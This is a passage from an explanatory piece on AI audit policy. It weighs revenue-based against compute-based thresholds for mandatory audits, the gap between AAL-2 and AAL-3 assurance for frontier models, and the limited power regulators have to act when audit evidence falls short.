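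Ng's worry about small developers applies less to a graded standard than to a uniform one. The Illinois audit duty begins at $500 million in annual revenue, and at that size a million-dollar AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a frontier model and escape the audit. Computing power is a better guide, but thresholds based on it will need regular revision because better training methods may let companies build equally capable models with less computing power.

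The objection that the strongest audits are missing where society needs them most is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research, and the leading developers to try out AAL-3 methods early. Until those methods work, an honest auditor of a model like Astra would report that the hazard requires AAL-3 and the evidence reaches AAL-2 at best. Restrictions can make up for some of the missing evidence, but a developer with impatient investors may decide that its restrictions are sufficient. An audit grade cannot force the developer to do more, and of the rules in force, only the EU's let a public authority order a general-purpose model off the market because the evidence falls short.
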